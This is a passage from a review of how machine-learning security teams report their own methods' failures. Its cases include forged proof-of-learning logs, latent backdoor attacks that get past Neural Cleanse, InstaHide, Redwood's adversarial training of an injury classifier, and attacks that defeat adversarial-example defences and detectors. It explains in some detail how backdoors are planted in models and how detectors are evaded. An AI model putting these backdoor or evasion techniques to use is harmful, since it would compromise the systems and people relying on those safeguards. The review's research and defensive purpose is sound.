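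E [ cost of the thief's log ] ≥ E [ cost of an honest log ]

Fang and colleagues tried to violate this and couldn't. They first tested whether a thief could reach the stolen weights by reordering the training data. They computed the update that each training image would produce on its own, and none of them moved a model closer to the stolen one, whether that model was untrained or had already trained for 200 epochs. Next they tried inventing data that would move the model towards the stolen weights, but this conflicted with the ordinary training goal. Finally, they gave the attacker control over the training algorithm, which the threat model does not allow. The model got closer to the stolen weights, but the distance was still well above zero after as much computation as honest training would have taken.

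These experiments suggest that such forgeries are hard, but the team acknowledges that they don't prove it. A proof would have to show that knowing the end point of a training run doesn't provide a shortcut to it, which is an open problem in the theory of deep learning. It therefore remains theoretically possible that such a forgery could take less computation than training. Even if finding genuine steps is hard, that offers little protection to anyone using the 2021 protocol, because an attacker who can pass the check with false steps doesn't need genuine ones.

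### What the forgeries cost

Fang and colleagues measured computation in forward passes, each of which is one run of the model. They estimate that computing a gradient takes about two more passes, so a real training step takes about 3 and a stretch of 100 steps takes about 300. Forging the same stretch by exploiting the loose threshold takes at most 1, because the attacker does no training. The true figure is well below 1, since the forger needs roughly one arithmetic operation per weight, while running an image network on a batch of 128 pictures takes far more.

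The attack on the *Q*-largest rule takes slightly more computation, because some of its updates have to be genuine. If the owner logs every step and the verifier checks 5 updates in an epoch of 390, the team's formula gives an average of 1.04 passes per update, compared with 3 for honest training. The difference grows when checkpoints are further apart.

The team estimates that the critics' second attack needs at least (43*n* + 1)*k* passes per stretch, where *n* is the number of rounds spent adjusting the images and *k* is the number of steps. With the critics' own values of 10 rounds and 100 steps, that is 43,100 passes, compared with 300 for honest training. The attack could save time only because the forged run had far fewer steps than the real one.

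The two teams disagree about how much computation each round takes. Zhang and colleagues counted three gradient computations, while Fang and colleagues timed the critics' released code and found each round equivalent to about fourteen. The critics' own timings still showed a saving within the ranges they reported. On either count, the original team's forgeries took far less computation and did not depend on a particular network or image collection, and the team released the code for them.

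### A threshold that scales with the update

The team also proposed a repair for the first problem. Let *g* be the update in the log and *g*′ the update the verifier gets by repeating it. Instead of comparing their difference with a fixed δ, the verifier accepts the update only if

‖*g* − *g*′‖ < α · min( ‖*g*‖, ‖*g*′‖ )

The double bars stand for length, and α is a constant. Small updates now have to be closer together to pass. In the example, the two updates of lengths 0.1 and 0.08 were 0.13 apart. With α at 1, the limit is 0.08, so the log fails. The honest update of length 3.0, which the verifier reproduced to within 0.15, still passes easily.

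The rule also limits how much the two updates can differ in direction. When α is 1, the difference between them must be the shortest side of the triangle they form, so the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees. A smaller α lowers that limit. This makes sense because training can tolerate a lot of noise, but not noise that regularly moves the model in the wrong direction.

In the team's tests, the new rule rejected both their own attack on the threshold and the critics' second attack. The rule might also have rejected honest training with very small steps, so the team trained a model with a learning rate, the setting that controls step size, 100 times smaller than usual. This training passed in all five runs.

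Fang and colleagues write that the rule stops "all current and past attacks", but those tests cover only the two attacks on the threshold, in a setup where the verifier checks every update. A better threshold can't catch a false update that the verifier never checks, so a verifier who still checks only the *Q* largest may remain exposed to the second kind of forgery. The rule can also be too lenient with large updates. With α at 1, the update of length 3.0 could be wrong by almost 3.0, whereas the old threshold allowed only 0.5. A verifier would probably want a smaller α, or a fixed upper limit on the error as well.

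The authors call the repair unproven for a more basic reason. They proved that each step has a best threshold, which is the smallest one that accepts the share of honest updates a verifier wants, such as 99%. But the proof doesn't show how to calculate it. The threshold's value depends on how noise behaves on a particular machine with particular software, and no one has a good enough model of that. Even with the best threshold, it is an open question whether an attacker could still get through. The authors conclude that nobody can currently prove a protocol of this kind robust.

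### What the team's inside knowledge added

An outside group could probably have found everything in the 2022 paper. The original code was public, and Zhang and colleagues had already used the published details to reproduce the original results. The new attacks don't seem to rely on old training runs or unpublished failures.

The designers did have a better idea of where to look. In 2021 they warned that an attacker who knew *Q* might get around the check by supplying *Q* legitimate large updates. They suggested a larger *Q*, extra random checks and regular tests of the model's performance, but did not evaluate any of these. A year later they built the attack and showed that it worked. The critics had concentrated on the threshold and did not exploit this weakness. The designers also knew which parts of their argument rested on experiments alone. In 2021 they only conjectured that running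 training backwards would take as much computation as running it forwards, and in 2022 they treated this as part of a more general open question.

The team could have done some of this before publishing. It designed the *Q*-largest rule to catch spliced logs and tested it against spliced logs, where the rule performed very well. But a forger who knows the rule has no reason to leave a large jump. The team had thought of an adaptive attack, as its warning about *Q* shows, but mentioned it in a paragraph instead of running it.

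Although this self-report also corrects a critic, it clearly isn't self-serving on the most important point. The title describes the protocol as more broken than people thought, and the paper's attacks need less computation and are more general than the critics'. A team trying to protect its reputation could have published only the objection about the checkpoint interval, which might have led readers to conclude that careful settings would make the protocol safe.

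The paper is less reliable about credit. Fang and colleagues write that the critics exploited the fixed threshold but did not identify it as a vulnerability. Yet the critics, Zhang and colleagues, had called a single threshold for the whole run "unreasonable" and suggested larger values early in training and smaller ones later, though they added that an attacker could adapt to this. The critics had seen the problem, even though the original team's rule is better because it adjusts to each update.

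The original team also faults the critics for assuming that the attacker knows δ, although in its own threat model the attacker knows both δ and *Q*. The 2021 paper suggested that the law might prescribe acceptable values for both, which would make them public.

The team's explanation of the failure also somewhat favours the team. The team stresses that a provably secure protocol has to wait for progress in learning theory, which seems right. But the two practical failures came from design choices, a fixed threshold and a check of only the largest updates, that could have been questioned without new theory. Readers can put a lot of trust in the team's statement that its protocol fails, since the team had every reason to wish otherwise, but its account of what the critics got wrong is best read alongside the critics' paper.

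### Proof-of-learning in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the idea of repeating parts of a training run, but recent work treats the original check as insecure. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) build on the idea and note that later work found ways to construct passing logs with less computation than training requires. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes checking training through gradient signals, lists in its bibliography both the 2021 protocol and the self-report, which appeared at a European security conference in 2023. At least some people working on this problem have therefore seen the correction.

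Nguyen and colleagues changed both parts of the protocol that had failed in practice. Their verifier measures the error in each segment relative to how far the weights moved, much as the 2022 repair does. It also picks segments at random, only after the trainer has committed to the log by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The trainer can no longer tailor the log to the check, because nobody knows in advance which segments the verifier will choose. Fang and colleagues had recommended more use of cryptographic commitments.

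If a fraction *s* of the segments is fabricated and the verifier draws *m* of them, the chance of catching a fabricated one is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*m*</sup>. When half the segments are fabricated, five draws give a 97% chance. But when one segment in 780 is fabricated, five draws find it less than 1% of the time. The spliced log is such a case, and the original team had chosen to check the largest updates in order to catch it. *SciCheck* also includes a statistical test of the whole run, which might detect a sudden jump.

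The results so far come from models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, on which the system rejected 0 to 4.4% of honest runs. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier also trains a reference model. The 2021 protocol had aimed for verification to take no more computation than training. Nguyen and colleagues state that neither part of their system is a formal proof system.

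In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) work at a larger scale, with language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. They mainly aim to establish which data went into a model. Their system records a compact fingerprint of the weights at each step and occasionally repeats a step to check it. For the largest model, this added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. They offer a proof that cheating is unlikely to succeed, but the fast version relies on the engineering assumption that the trainer cannot tamper with a disguised program running alongside the training. They consider the older method of saving and replaying full checkpoints resource-intensive, and fully cryptographic proofs usually too slow to be practical.

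Other groups are working on the noise that made a threshold necessary. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes the difficulty the original team met in 2021, that an honest computation can give different numbers on different hardware, or even on the same hardware when it schedules the work differently. *Verde* (2025) uses specially designed operations to make training reproducible, with a training overhead of 1.6× for a language model with about a billion parameters. If repeated steps matched exactly, the verifier could set δ to zero, and forgeries that rely on staying within the threshold would fail. The verifier would still have to decide which steps to repeat, and we still wouldn't know whether a thief can find a genuine route to the stolen weights that takes less computation.

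## The forms a self-report takes

The proof-of-learning team devoted a whole paper to its self-report and named the failure in the title. Other teams have chosen less conspicuous forms. A team can publish a new paper that attacks its old method, retest the method in a later study, attach a correction to the original paper, or write a blog post. These are listed roughly from most to least visible to other researchers.

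The order changes for a reader who has only the original open, because an attached correction is immediately visible while the other three forms have to be searched for. Three projects together cover all four forms: the backdoor detector Neural Cleanse, the privacy method InstaHide, and a text classifier built by Redwood Research. The projects are from 2019 to 2022, so their technical findings are dated, but researchers can still choose from the same forms.

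### A new paper with a new attack

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presents a defence that looks for backdoors in image classifiers. A backdoor might make a model read any road sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed limit.

Neural Cleanse takes each possible answer, or label, in turn and searches for the smallest patch of pixels that would push every picture into that label. For most labels the patch has to be large, because it must turn any sign at all into, say, a speed limit. A backdoor provides a shortcut. If *t* is the attacker's label, the patch for *t* can be no larger than the trigger, which Wang and colleagues write as

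δ<sub>∀→t</sub> ≤ |T<sub>t</sub>| ≪ min δ<sub>∀→i</sub>, where the minimum runs over every other label *i*

Here δ<sub>∀→t</sub> is the smallest change that sends all pictures to label *t*, and |T<sub>t</sub>| is the size of the trigger. An unusually small change therefore suggests a backdoor. In the code's sample output, for a model that reads traffic signs, the median size of the change is 64.5, but for one label it is 16.1. The gap is 3.65 times the usual spread between labels, so the program flags that label.

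Wang and colleagues called this the first "robust and generalizable" system for detecting and removing backdoors. That same month, four of the seven authors released a preprint, *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), about a kind of backdoor that their defence doesn't handle. Yuanshun Yao, Huiying Li, Haitao Zheng and Ben Zhao were the preprint's only authors. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) presented the conference version, *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, in November.

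The attack concerns transfer learning, in which a company adapts a large downloaded "teacher" model to its own task. The company copies most of the teacher's layers, adds a new last layer, and trains this "student" on its own data with the early layers frozen. (Both terms have different meanings in distillation.) An ordinary backdoor depends on the last layer, so replacing that layer destroys it.

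A latent backdoor depends on a middle layer instead. The attacker first trains the teacher model to recognise a target person, then adjusts the weights so that, at the chosen layer, any picture with the trigger looks like a picture of the target. Finally, the attacker deletes the target from the list of answers. If someone later builds a student model that has to recognise this person, normal training completes the backdoor. The slides for the conference talk give the example of a doctoral student who plants a backdoor so that, five years later, her department's face recognition system mistakes her for her adviser and approves her thesis.

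The attack succeeded 96.6% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% of the time on traffic signs, faces and irises when it used several pictures of the target. Neural Cleanse cannot check the teacher, because the target isn't among the teacher's labels. Yao and colleagues ran it on an infected student, and it reconstructed a trigger that "differs significantly from the actual trigger". They suggest this happened because Neural Cleanse searches from the pixels to the final label, while the attacker's change ends at a middle layer.

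The researchers don't report how often Neural Cleanse flagged an infected student model. Neural Cleanse flags a model when the patch it reconstructs is unusually small, whatever the patch looks like, so it could still flag a student whose patch it reconstructed wrongly. Their evidence against Neural Cleanse is therefore weaker than the proof-of-learning team's evidence against its own protocol.

The paper does offer retraining more layers as an alternative defence. When the attacker placed the backdoor in the fourteenth of sixteen layers, retraining any earlier layer reduced the attack's success to zero. But the student's accuracy fell as the team retrained more layers on the same data, and the user doesn't know which layer the attacker chose.

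Whether this result counts as a break is debatable. The original threat model was a user who receives a model that already contains a backdoor, and Wang and colleagues said that this matched two earlier attacks. That description doesn't obviously cover a latent backdoor, which becomes active only during the user's own training. But the user still ends up with an infected model, and the word "generalizable" encouraged readers to expect protection against more than two attacks. The result looks more like a newly discovered limit of the defence than evidence that a reported number was false.

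Someone who reads only the Neural Cleanse paper will learn none of this. The code's notes warn that incorrect settings can cause poor detection, but they don't mention latent backdoors. A reader looking for later work has to open a paper that doesn't name Neural Cleanse in its title or abstract, then find one paragraph in the section on defences. That paragraph doesn't indicate that the two papers share authors. Elsewhere, the preprint twice calls the defence "Neuron Cleanse". The talk was more direct and listed Neural Cleanse on a slide headed "Failed Defenses".

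The following year, Yao (2020) included both the defence and the attack in one dissertation, *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*. It also has a chapter on triggers that are physical objects, such as sunglasses. The existing defences tested there, including Neural Cleanse, all performed poorly. Yet the end of the Neural Cleanse chapter lists only large triggers, the amount of computation required and the need to choose a threshold as limitations. There, Yao also describes the defence as still the state of the art and notes that an open-source security library led by IBM had adopted it. Yao does then ask whether the chapter's assumptions hold in real systems, and refers readers to the next chapter for the answer.

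The dissertation also describes two ideas the team tried and abandoned before Neural Cleanse. One was to remove neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, in the hope that these carried the backdoor. On a traffic sign model, removing 78.1% of the neurons in one layer reduced ordinary accuracy to 60.4%, while the backdoor still worked more than 82.3% of the time. Outsiders rarely learn about failed attempts like this one, although knowing about them can save other people from repeating them.

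### A re-evaluation inside a later study

InstaHide is a way of disguising private pictures before a model trains on them. Yangsibo Huang, Zhao Song, Kai Li and Sanjeev Arora proposed it in 2020. It replaces each private picture *x* with

σ ∘ ( λ<sub>1</sub>*x* + λ<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + … + λ<sub>k</sub>*s*<sub>k</sub> )

The *s* terms are other pictures, the λ terms are random weights that add up to 1, and σ flips the sign of each pixel at random. When *k* is 4, the result is a blend of four pictures that looks like noise to a person. A model can still learn from it, and the method's designers reported an accuracy loss of less than 6%.

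Carlini and other outside researchers found a weakness first, showing in 2020 that an attacker who holds the disguised pictures can recover the originals from a small collection. They trained a network to recognise when two disguised pictures contain the same original, sorted the pictures into groups, and solved for the original in each group.

A year later, InstaHide's four authors and Samyak Gupta tested the method alongside two other defences in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021). In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each sends only a gradient, which shows how its data would change the model. An eavesdropper may be able to reconstruct an organisation's pictures by searching for ones that would produce the same gradient.

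Huang and colleagues used the weaker of InstaHide's two versions, which mixes private pictures only with one another and not with public ones. With batches of 32 pictures, they found that the private pictures were still "vaguely identifiable", and concluded that this version alone could not stop the attack. They then added gradient pruning, which sets the smallest values in the gradient to zero. With 90% of the values removed, the recovered pictures became almost unrecognisable. The model was 86.1% accurate, compared with 93.4% for a model with no defence.

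The other methods did worse on their own. Blending pictures without flipping signs left them highly recognisable. An earlier paper had recommended pruning 70% of the gradient, but that was no longer enough. Huang and colleagues estimated that pruning alone would have to remove at least 99.9%, which would lower accuracy by about 10 points. Readers could make this comparison because the weakness was reported inside a broader study, which is an advantage over a self-report on a single method.

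But the concession is narrow, because it concerns the weaker version of InstaHide in a setting that the original paper had not tested. The researchers also gave the attacker information that a real one would lack, including which pictures had gone into each blend and with what weights. They describe the outside attack and use it as a tool, but they don't say what it means for the claims made in 2020. Their abstract understates a loss of 7 points when it concludes that the best attacks "can currently be defended against with minor data utility loss".

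The difference between InstaHide failing alone and working with pruning is also less clear than the wording suggests. Huang and colleagues measured how different each recovered picture looked from the original, with higher scores meaning less leakage. For batches of 32, the average score was 0.45 with no defence, 0.69 with InstaHide and 0.73 with pruning added. Most of the improvement came from InstaHide, so the verdict that only the combination works depends heavily on how the pictures look to a person.

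Their estimates of attack time also favour InstaHide. For an organisation with 5,000 pictures, they calculate that recovering one picture takes a quarter of an hour on one graphics processor without a defence and 934 hours with InstaHide, over 3,000 times as long. But the attack on InstaHide recovers the whole collection in those 934 hours. On the same assumptions, recovering all 5,000 pictures without the defence would take about 10 hours, so InstaHide slows an attacker who wants the whole collection by a factor of about 100.

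For 500,000 pictures, the estimate rises to 4.2 million hours. Almost 99% of this comes from the step of the 2020 attack that sorts disguised pictures into groups, so a faster sorting method would sharply reduce the estimate. Like a measured robust accuracy, a time estimate based on known attacks is only an upper bound.

The original InstaHide paper was published before this study existed. A reader of the study might not recognise it as a self-report, since neither its title nor its abstract mentions InstaHide. Even someone who read the whole paper could take it as a recommendation, because it ends by advising the use of InstaHide together with pruning.

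### A note on the original and a post to explain it

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an attempt to make a language model extremely reliable at one task. The model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a second model, the classifier, rejected any continuation in which someone got hurt. Injuries stood in for catastrophes, failures so serious that even one is too many. The team hoped to build a system that, as far as it could tell, never let an injury through.

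The main method was adversarial training, using invented stories instead of the tiny pixel changes that image researchers had used. Contractors looked for passages that described an injury but still got past the classifier. Software showed them which words most affected the classifier's output and suggested replacements. The team then trained the classifier on the passages they found.

In its first blog post, the team reported that training had made the classifier more robust against all three kinds of attacker it had tried, with no loss on ordinary text. Contractors with the software needed 13 minutes to find a failure before the training and 26 minutes afterwards. On random text, the team estimated that 0.003% of accepted continuations contained an injury before the training and 0.002% afterwards, with a large margin of error. The team presented this as progress towards techniques that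 could make an advanced AI less likely to hide its real aims from its makers.

The post also described the software as a powerful attack. Finding one failure by random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 examples and cost about $10,000. A contractor using the software could find one for about $8, which the team called roughly 1,000 times cheaper.

In the comments, one reader asked whether the project had worked, given that finding a failure took only twice as long as before. A team member replied that the progress was real but he had hoped for more, and guessed that one of the tools made attacks about ten times faster. Another reader pointed out that the figure of 1,000 compared people who had the software with random sampling, when the obvious comparison was with people who didn't have it. The team then ran that comparison and found that the software made contractors about twice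 as fast.

In September 2022, Redwood's Daniel Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had achieved. The team added a note at the top of its first post on the project, calling that post's tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results" and linking to the new one.

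According to dmz, adversarial training had neither reduced the failure rate on random text nor removed blatant failures. After the paper came out, a colleague used the software to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury, low enough to pass. Finding this example took about 40 minutes.

The old measurements did not change, and readers of the first post could already see that 13 minutes had become 26 and 0.003% had become 0.002%. The team withdrew its interpretation of those numbers and supplied evidence that the interpretation had been too favourable. A rule requiring authors to correct only false figures would not have covered this case.

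Ziegler also gave several reasons for the failure, which he labelled "informed speculation". The classifiers were small and had only about 6,000 adversarial examples to learn from, and they didn't learn them well. With the cut-off at a probability of 50%, the classifier judged more than 99% of a held-out set of software-assisted passages to be harmless. In the matching training set, people had labelled 79% of the passages as injurious. (The project's real cut-off was much stricter.)

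The contractors' instructions may have made things worse. The team had asked them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases. In one, a character only hints that someone slit a throat the day before. The classifier never trained on blatant examples like the exploding eyes, so it is not surprising that it missed them.

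The team had also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final version of the software. Many contractors found a simple trick and kept using it. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the style of the passages they wrote this way, which would make it harder to fool in the test without making it more reliable elsewhere. Thermometer encoding had a similar problem, because its designers trained and tested with the same attack.

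Finally, the task was a poor model of the danger the team had in mind. A classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand a sentence. A larger model would have reduced such failures, but the team wouldn't have learned much about systems capable enough to cause serious harm.

Ziegler said the project had not shown that adversarial training cannot work, because the team's own choices might explain the failure. The team offered no replacement classifier. It moved to simpler tasks that a computer can check automatically, where it expected to learn faster.

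Readers of the first post now see the note before the claims, but people who downloaded the first version of the paper see neither the note nor the later post. A team member did say in the comments that an updated version with the new comparison was on its way. Researchers can publish a post quickly and include guesses that reviewers might want removed, but many of the people who need the post won't find it unless the original links to it.

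### How the cases compare

Redwood's team and the Chicago group reported weaknesses that no outsider had published, although readers of Redwood's post had already asked questions that pointed to the problem. In the InstaHide and proof-of-learning cases, outsiders published an attack first. This affects how much credit the researchers deserve for speaking up, since staying silent about a flaw that is already public protects very little.

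The delays are harder to interpret. The Chicago group's preprint appeared in the same month as its Neural Cleanse talk, Redwood's correction later in the same year as its first post, and the InstaHide study the year after the original. But the teams may have known about the weaknesses before they published them. Yao and colleagues must have done much of their work on latent backdoors before May 2019, while the Neural Cleanse paper was awaiting presentation. It is unclear whether they could still have added a warning to it.

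The teams with new results published their self-reports as papers. Yao and colleagues had a strong attack and a partial defence against it, and Huang and colleagues had a combination of methods that worked better than any single one. Redwood, which had neither a fix nor a firm negative result, used a blog post. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but a weakness is plausibly harder to turn into a paper without an attractive new result to accompany it.

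Redwood's was also the only original of the three that clearly directs readers to the correction. The team controlled the page and could edit it in a few minutes, whereas authors usually can't change a printed conference paper. But a team can use more than one form. The Chicago group could have published its new paper and also added a sentence about latent backdoors to the notes that come with its code, which would have reached users who never look up later research.

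These known cases are a selected sample. They came to light because the authors published something and somebody noticed that the names on the two documents overlapped. A team that quietly abandons a method, repairs the code without comment or never runs the stronger attack leaves nothing to find. Some self-reports probably also go unnoticed, because authors often cite their own earlier work as if someone else had written it. The cases show several ways that teams can report their own failures, but we can't use them to estimate how often teams do so or how quickly a typical team does.

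## When outsiders find the weakness first

Outsiders had already published attacks on InstaHide and proof-of-learning when the designers reported on those methods. Designers in that position can't keep the weakness private, but how they choose to respond affects how soon other people can tell who is right.

Outsiders usually begin with the paper and the code. They look for results that shouldn't be possible, guess why the original attack failed and build a stronger one. Before publishing, they write to the designers, often offering the attack code or a set of altered pictures that fool the model. This is useful because the designers know how the defence should run and may notice that the outsiders have attacked something other than the intended defence. The designers can confirm the result, dispute it, repair the defence or say nothing.

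Several exchanges of this kind about image classifiers took place between 2018 and January 2025. The figures in them are now of historical interest, but the same questions arise for newer systems. In 2025, for example, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve language model defences, whose designers then had a result to confirm or dispute.

### Cooperation before publication

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) covers thirteen defences from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. When the attackers expected two defences to fail for the same reason, they chose only one. They reported on every defence they initially chose, so they did not select cases by result. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, wrote down guesses about why it might fail, and made an attack more complex only when a simpler one had failed.

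Almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own, which hardly anyone had done in 2017. But they often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. The attackers substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences, leaving most of the defences no more robust than an undefended model.

The attackers wrote to all the designers and offered them code or altered pictures to check the results with. The designers' confirmations for twelve papers are strong support, because the designers had good reason to look for mistakes. They could agree without giving up their ideas, since the attackers said that some versions of these techniques might still improve robustness. But the designers gave their agreement to the attackers, so someone who reads only one of the twelve defence papers won't learn of it.

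The honeypot defence shows what designers can gain by cooperating earlier. Its designers included Ben Zhao and Haitao Zheng, who had also worked on Neural Cleanse. The designers planted a backdoor in their own model as bait. An ordinary attack tends to find this backdoor, and the pictures it produces then cause activity inside the network that resembles the backdoor's known signature. The defence rejects any picture whose activity is too close to that signature. The designers reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks.

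The designers gave Carlini early access to the code. His first attack looked for a picture that would both fool the classifier and avoid the signature, and it reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The designers had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference. He then alternated between the two goals, using the next step to hide from the detector whenever the picture already fooled the classifier. The AUC fell to 0.02, so the detector nearly always rated attacked pictures as less suspicious than normal ones. An attacker who didn't know the signature could estimate it by averaging the network's activity over a batch of attacked pictures.

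Carlini's attack took two and a half hours, and he finished it before the designers had completed the conference version of their paper. According to *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, they added randomness and extra layers to the defence for that version, which mitigated the attack. The conference paper therefore describes the amended defence, which Carlini did not test. He left open whether a stronger attack would succeed against it.

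### A concession about different models

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed a variant of adversarial training. The method trains a network to give a picture and its altered version similar logits, which are the class scores before the last layer turns them into probabilities. It does this by minimising

E [ L( x, y ) + λ · D( *f*(x), *f*(x + δ) ) ]

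Here L is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture x with label y, *f* gives the logits, δ is the change that an attack found, and D measures the distance between the logits for the unaltered and altered pictures. The constant λ sets how much that distance counts.

On ImageNet, the designers reported 27.9% accuracy under a white-box attack, compared with 1.5% for earlier adversarial training. They considered only targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Robustness to targeted attacks is a weaker claim than robustness to attackers who will accept any wrong answer.

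The designers released their code in July 2018, according to the notes for a later project, *evaluating logit pairing methods*. That month, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reported in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that a released model was 0.6% accurate under a targeted attack. They had started with the designers' test program and found that accuracy dropped significantly when the attack took 100 steps instead of 20. They then wrote a standard attack that ran for up to 1,000 steps and produced the attacker's chosen answer 98.6% of the time.

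The designers accepted this result in private correspondence, but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released and were still investigating. They had therefore conceded only that a released model failed, and outsiders couldn't check the published figure without the unreleased models. The paper's online abstract still gives 27.9% and does not mention the released model's failure.

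Later that year, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested the method more widely. They attacked another released model, trained for a smaller version of ImageNet, using more and larger steps and restarting from 100 random points, which reduced its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%. The original paper had also proposed two faster variants, but the designers had released no models for them, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. On handwritten digits, one variant's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 5.0% and the other's from 62.4% to 4.1%.

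They also pointed out that Engstrom and colleagues had tested a model trained on clean examples, whereas the designers mainly recommended combining logit pairing with adversarial training. On the smaller ImageNet, this combination did slightly better than adversarial training alone. When half the training pictures were altered, logit pairing raised robust accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5%. When all of them were altered, robust accuracy rose from 16.3% to 16.5%, but ordinary accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether even these gains were real or whether logit pairing had just made the attack's search harder. The 0.6% figure is a fair assessment of one released model, but it doesn't show that every version of the method is useless.

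### Four versions of Sabre

Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras, filters noise out of an input before a network classifies it. It was published at IEEE S&P 2024, a leading security conference. Its reported accuracy was higher than is possible when an attacker can turn any image into a plain grey square.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* traces the reported robustness to the test program, which used a crude substitute for the filter's gradient even though the real gradient was usable. Carlini changed one line to remove the substitute, and with enough attack steps accuracy fell to 0% on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Diallo and Patras accepted that this attack worked, then released new code that also rounded each pixel's brightness, a step their paper had not described. According to Carlini, they told him that rounding had always been part of the defence but wasn't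 important enough to describe.

The new step had a bug that made its gradient point away from the pictures that fool the model. Carlini worked around this with another one-line change, and his attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. He had trained that model himself because the designers could not supply one. They replied that CIFAR-10 needed a further adjustment. Carlini says he emailed them six times over six weeks to ask what it was, then asked the conference's programme chairs for help. He published his criticism on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference.

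In late May, Diallo and Patras released a third version with a trained model, and Carlini reduced the model's accuracy to 0% the same day. A fourth version, on 4 June, removed the rounding. According to Carlini, they said this code matched the original experiments, although they had earlier said that the rounding was necessary and that they had left it out by accident. When he ran their test program on the new code, the model was 100% accurate under attack, whereas the paper had reported 93%. He concluded that this code could not have produced the published results. His own attack then reduced the model's accuracy to 4%.

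Carlini also printed a reply from Diallo and Patras in full. They wrote it after seeing an advance copy of his criticisms of their evaluation, so it doesn't discuss the later code. Readers therefore have to rely on his account of private emails to learn why the pair changed the code.

Some of their points are reasonable. They objected that he had used GPT-4, a language model, to find flaws in their paper, since such models make factual mistakes, though he had checked its answers. In reply to his claim that they never tested the defence with parts removed, they pointed to an appendix that tests Sabre without some of its non-core parts. His printed response doesn't address this. He had also complained that their figures for ordinary adversarial training were far too low, and they explained that they had trained that model with a 7-step attack instead of the usual 40-step one. This may account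 for the low figures, but it also made Sabre's advantage look larger.

Diallo and Patras's other explanations are weaker. In one test, Sabre was more accurate on attacked inputs than on ordinary ones. They said it filters more strongly when there is more noise, so it may clean up an attacked input better. That could be true, but it would mean an attacker does better by leaving the input alone, so the attacks in the paper were too weak to measure robustness. They also accepted that the grey square argument is sound in theory but replied that no particular attack is guaranteed to find such a picture, even though an attacker doesn't need to search for a grey square.

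The most important disagreement was over the term "adaptive attack". Diallo and Patras used it to mean choosing the most effective of several standard attacks for each input, and left attacks designed specifically against Sabre to future work. They may well have believed their claim of robustness to adaptive attacks, but it covered much less than most readers would have assumed.

### When the critics make the mistake

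In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a classifier that processes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from many layers of the network. In November 2024, four other researchers, including Carlini, reported an attack that reduced its accuracy to nearly zero.

Fort tried to reproduce the attack with his own program, which tracked how much each pixel had changed, and got inconsistent results. He then found the reason in the critics' code and described it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The attack was supposed to change each pixel by at most 8 levels of brightness out of 255. It ran for up to 20 rounds, but the code applied the limit to the change within each round instead of the total change from the original picture.

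For example, a pixel with a brightness of 60 should have stayed between 52 and 68. With the bug, it could reach 68 after one round, 76 after two and 220 after twenty. When Fort reran the code, the change in brightness grew to about 15.8 levels after two rounds and 23.6 after three.

Jie Zhang, the critics' first author, confirmed the mistake by email on 10 December 2024, and the senior author, Florian Tramèr, apologised publicly two days later. The critics then joined three researchers who had been testing the same defence separately, and together they issued a corrected report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024). They describe the error on the first page and thank Fort for finding it. They put the excess at 10 times the limit, whereas Fort says it was up to 20 times. The two figures needn't conflict, since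 twenty rounds allow a twentyfold excess, while the worst picture Fort shows exceeds the limit about tenfold.

The corrected attack still reduced robust accuracy from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. It worked mainly by getting around the defence's unusual rule for combining the layers' predictions, which masked the gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced the rule with a plain average, found images that fooled this simpler model, and used them against the real one. On CIFAR-10, this alone reduced accuracy from 54.0% to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over the defence's random noise, taking more steps and changing the loss accounted for most of the remaining drop. The defence's original evaluation had also scored 60% on a version of Zimmermann and colleagues' planted-weakness test, far below their pass mark of 95%.

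The critics were therefore right that the published robustness was much too high, but their own estimate was too low. Robustness also depends on the model. Fort measured robustness of over 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger model, using his own properly limited attacks, and called the figure preliminary. He described the code the critics had used as a quick demonstration. They replied that they had relied on the official release because the larger models and the code to train them were not public.

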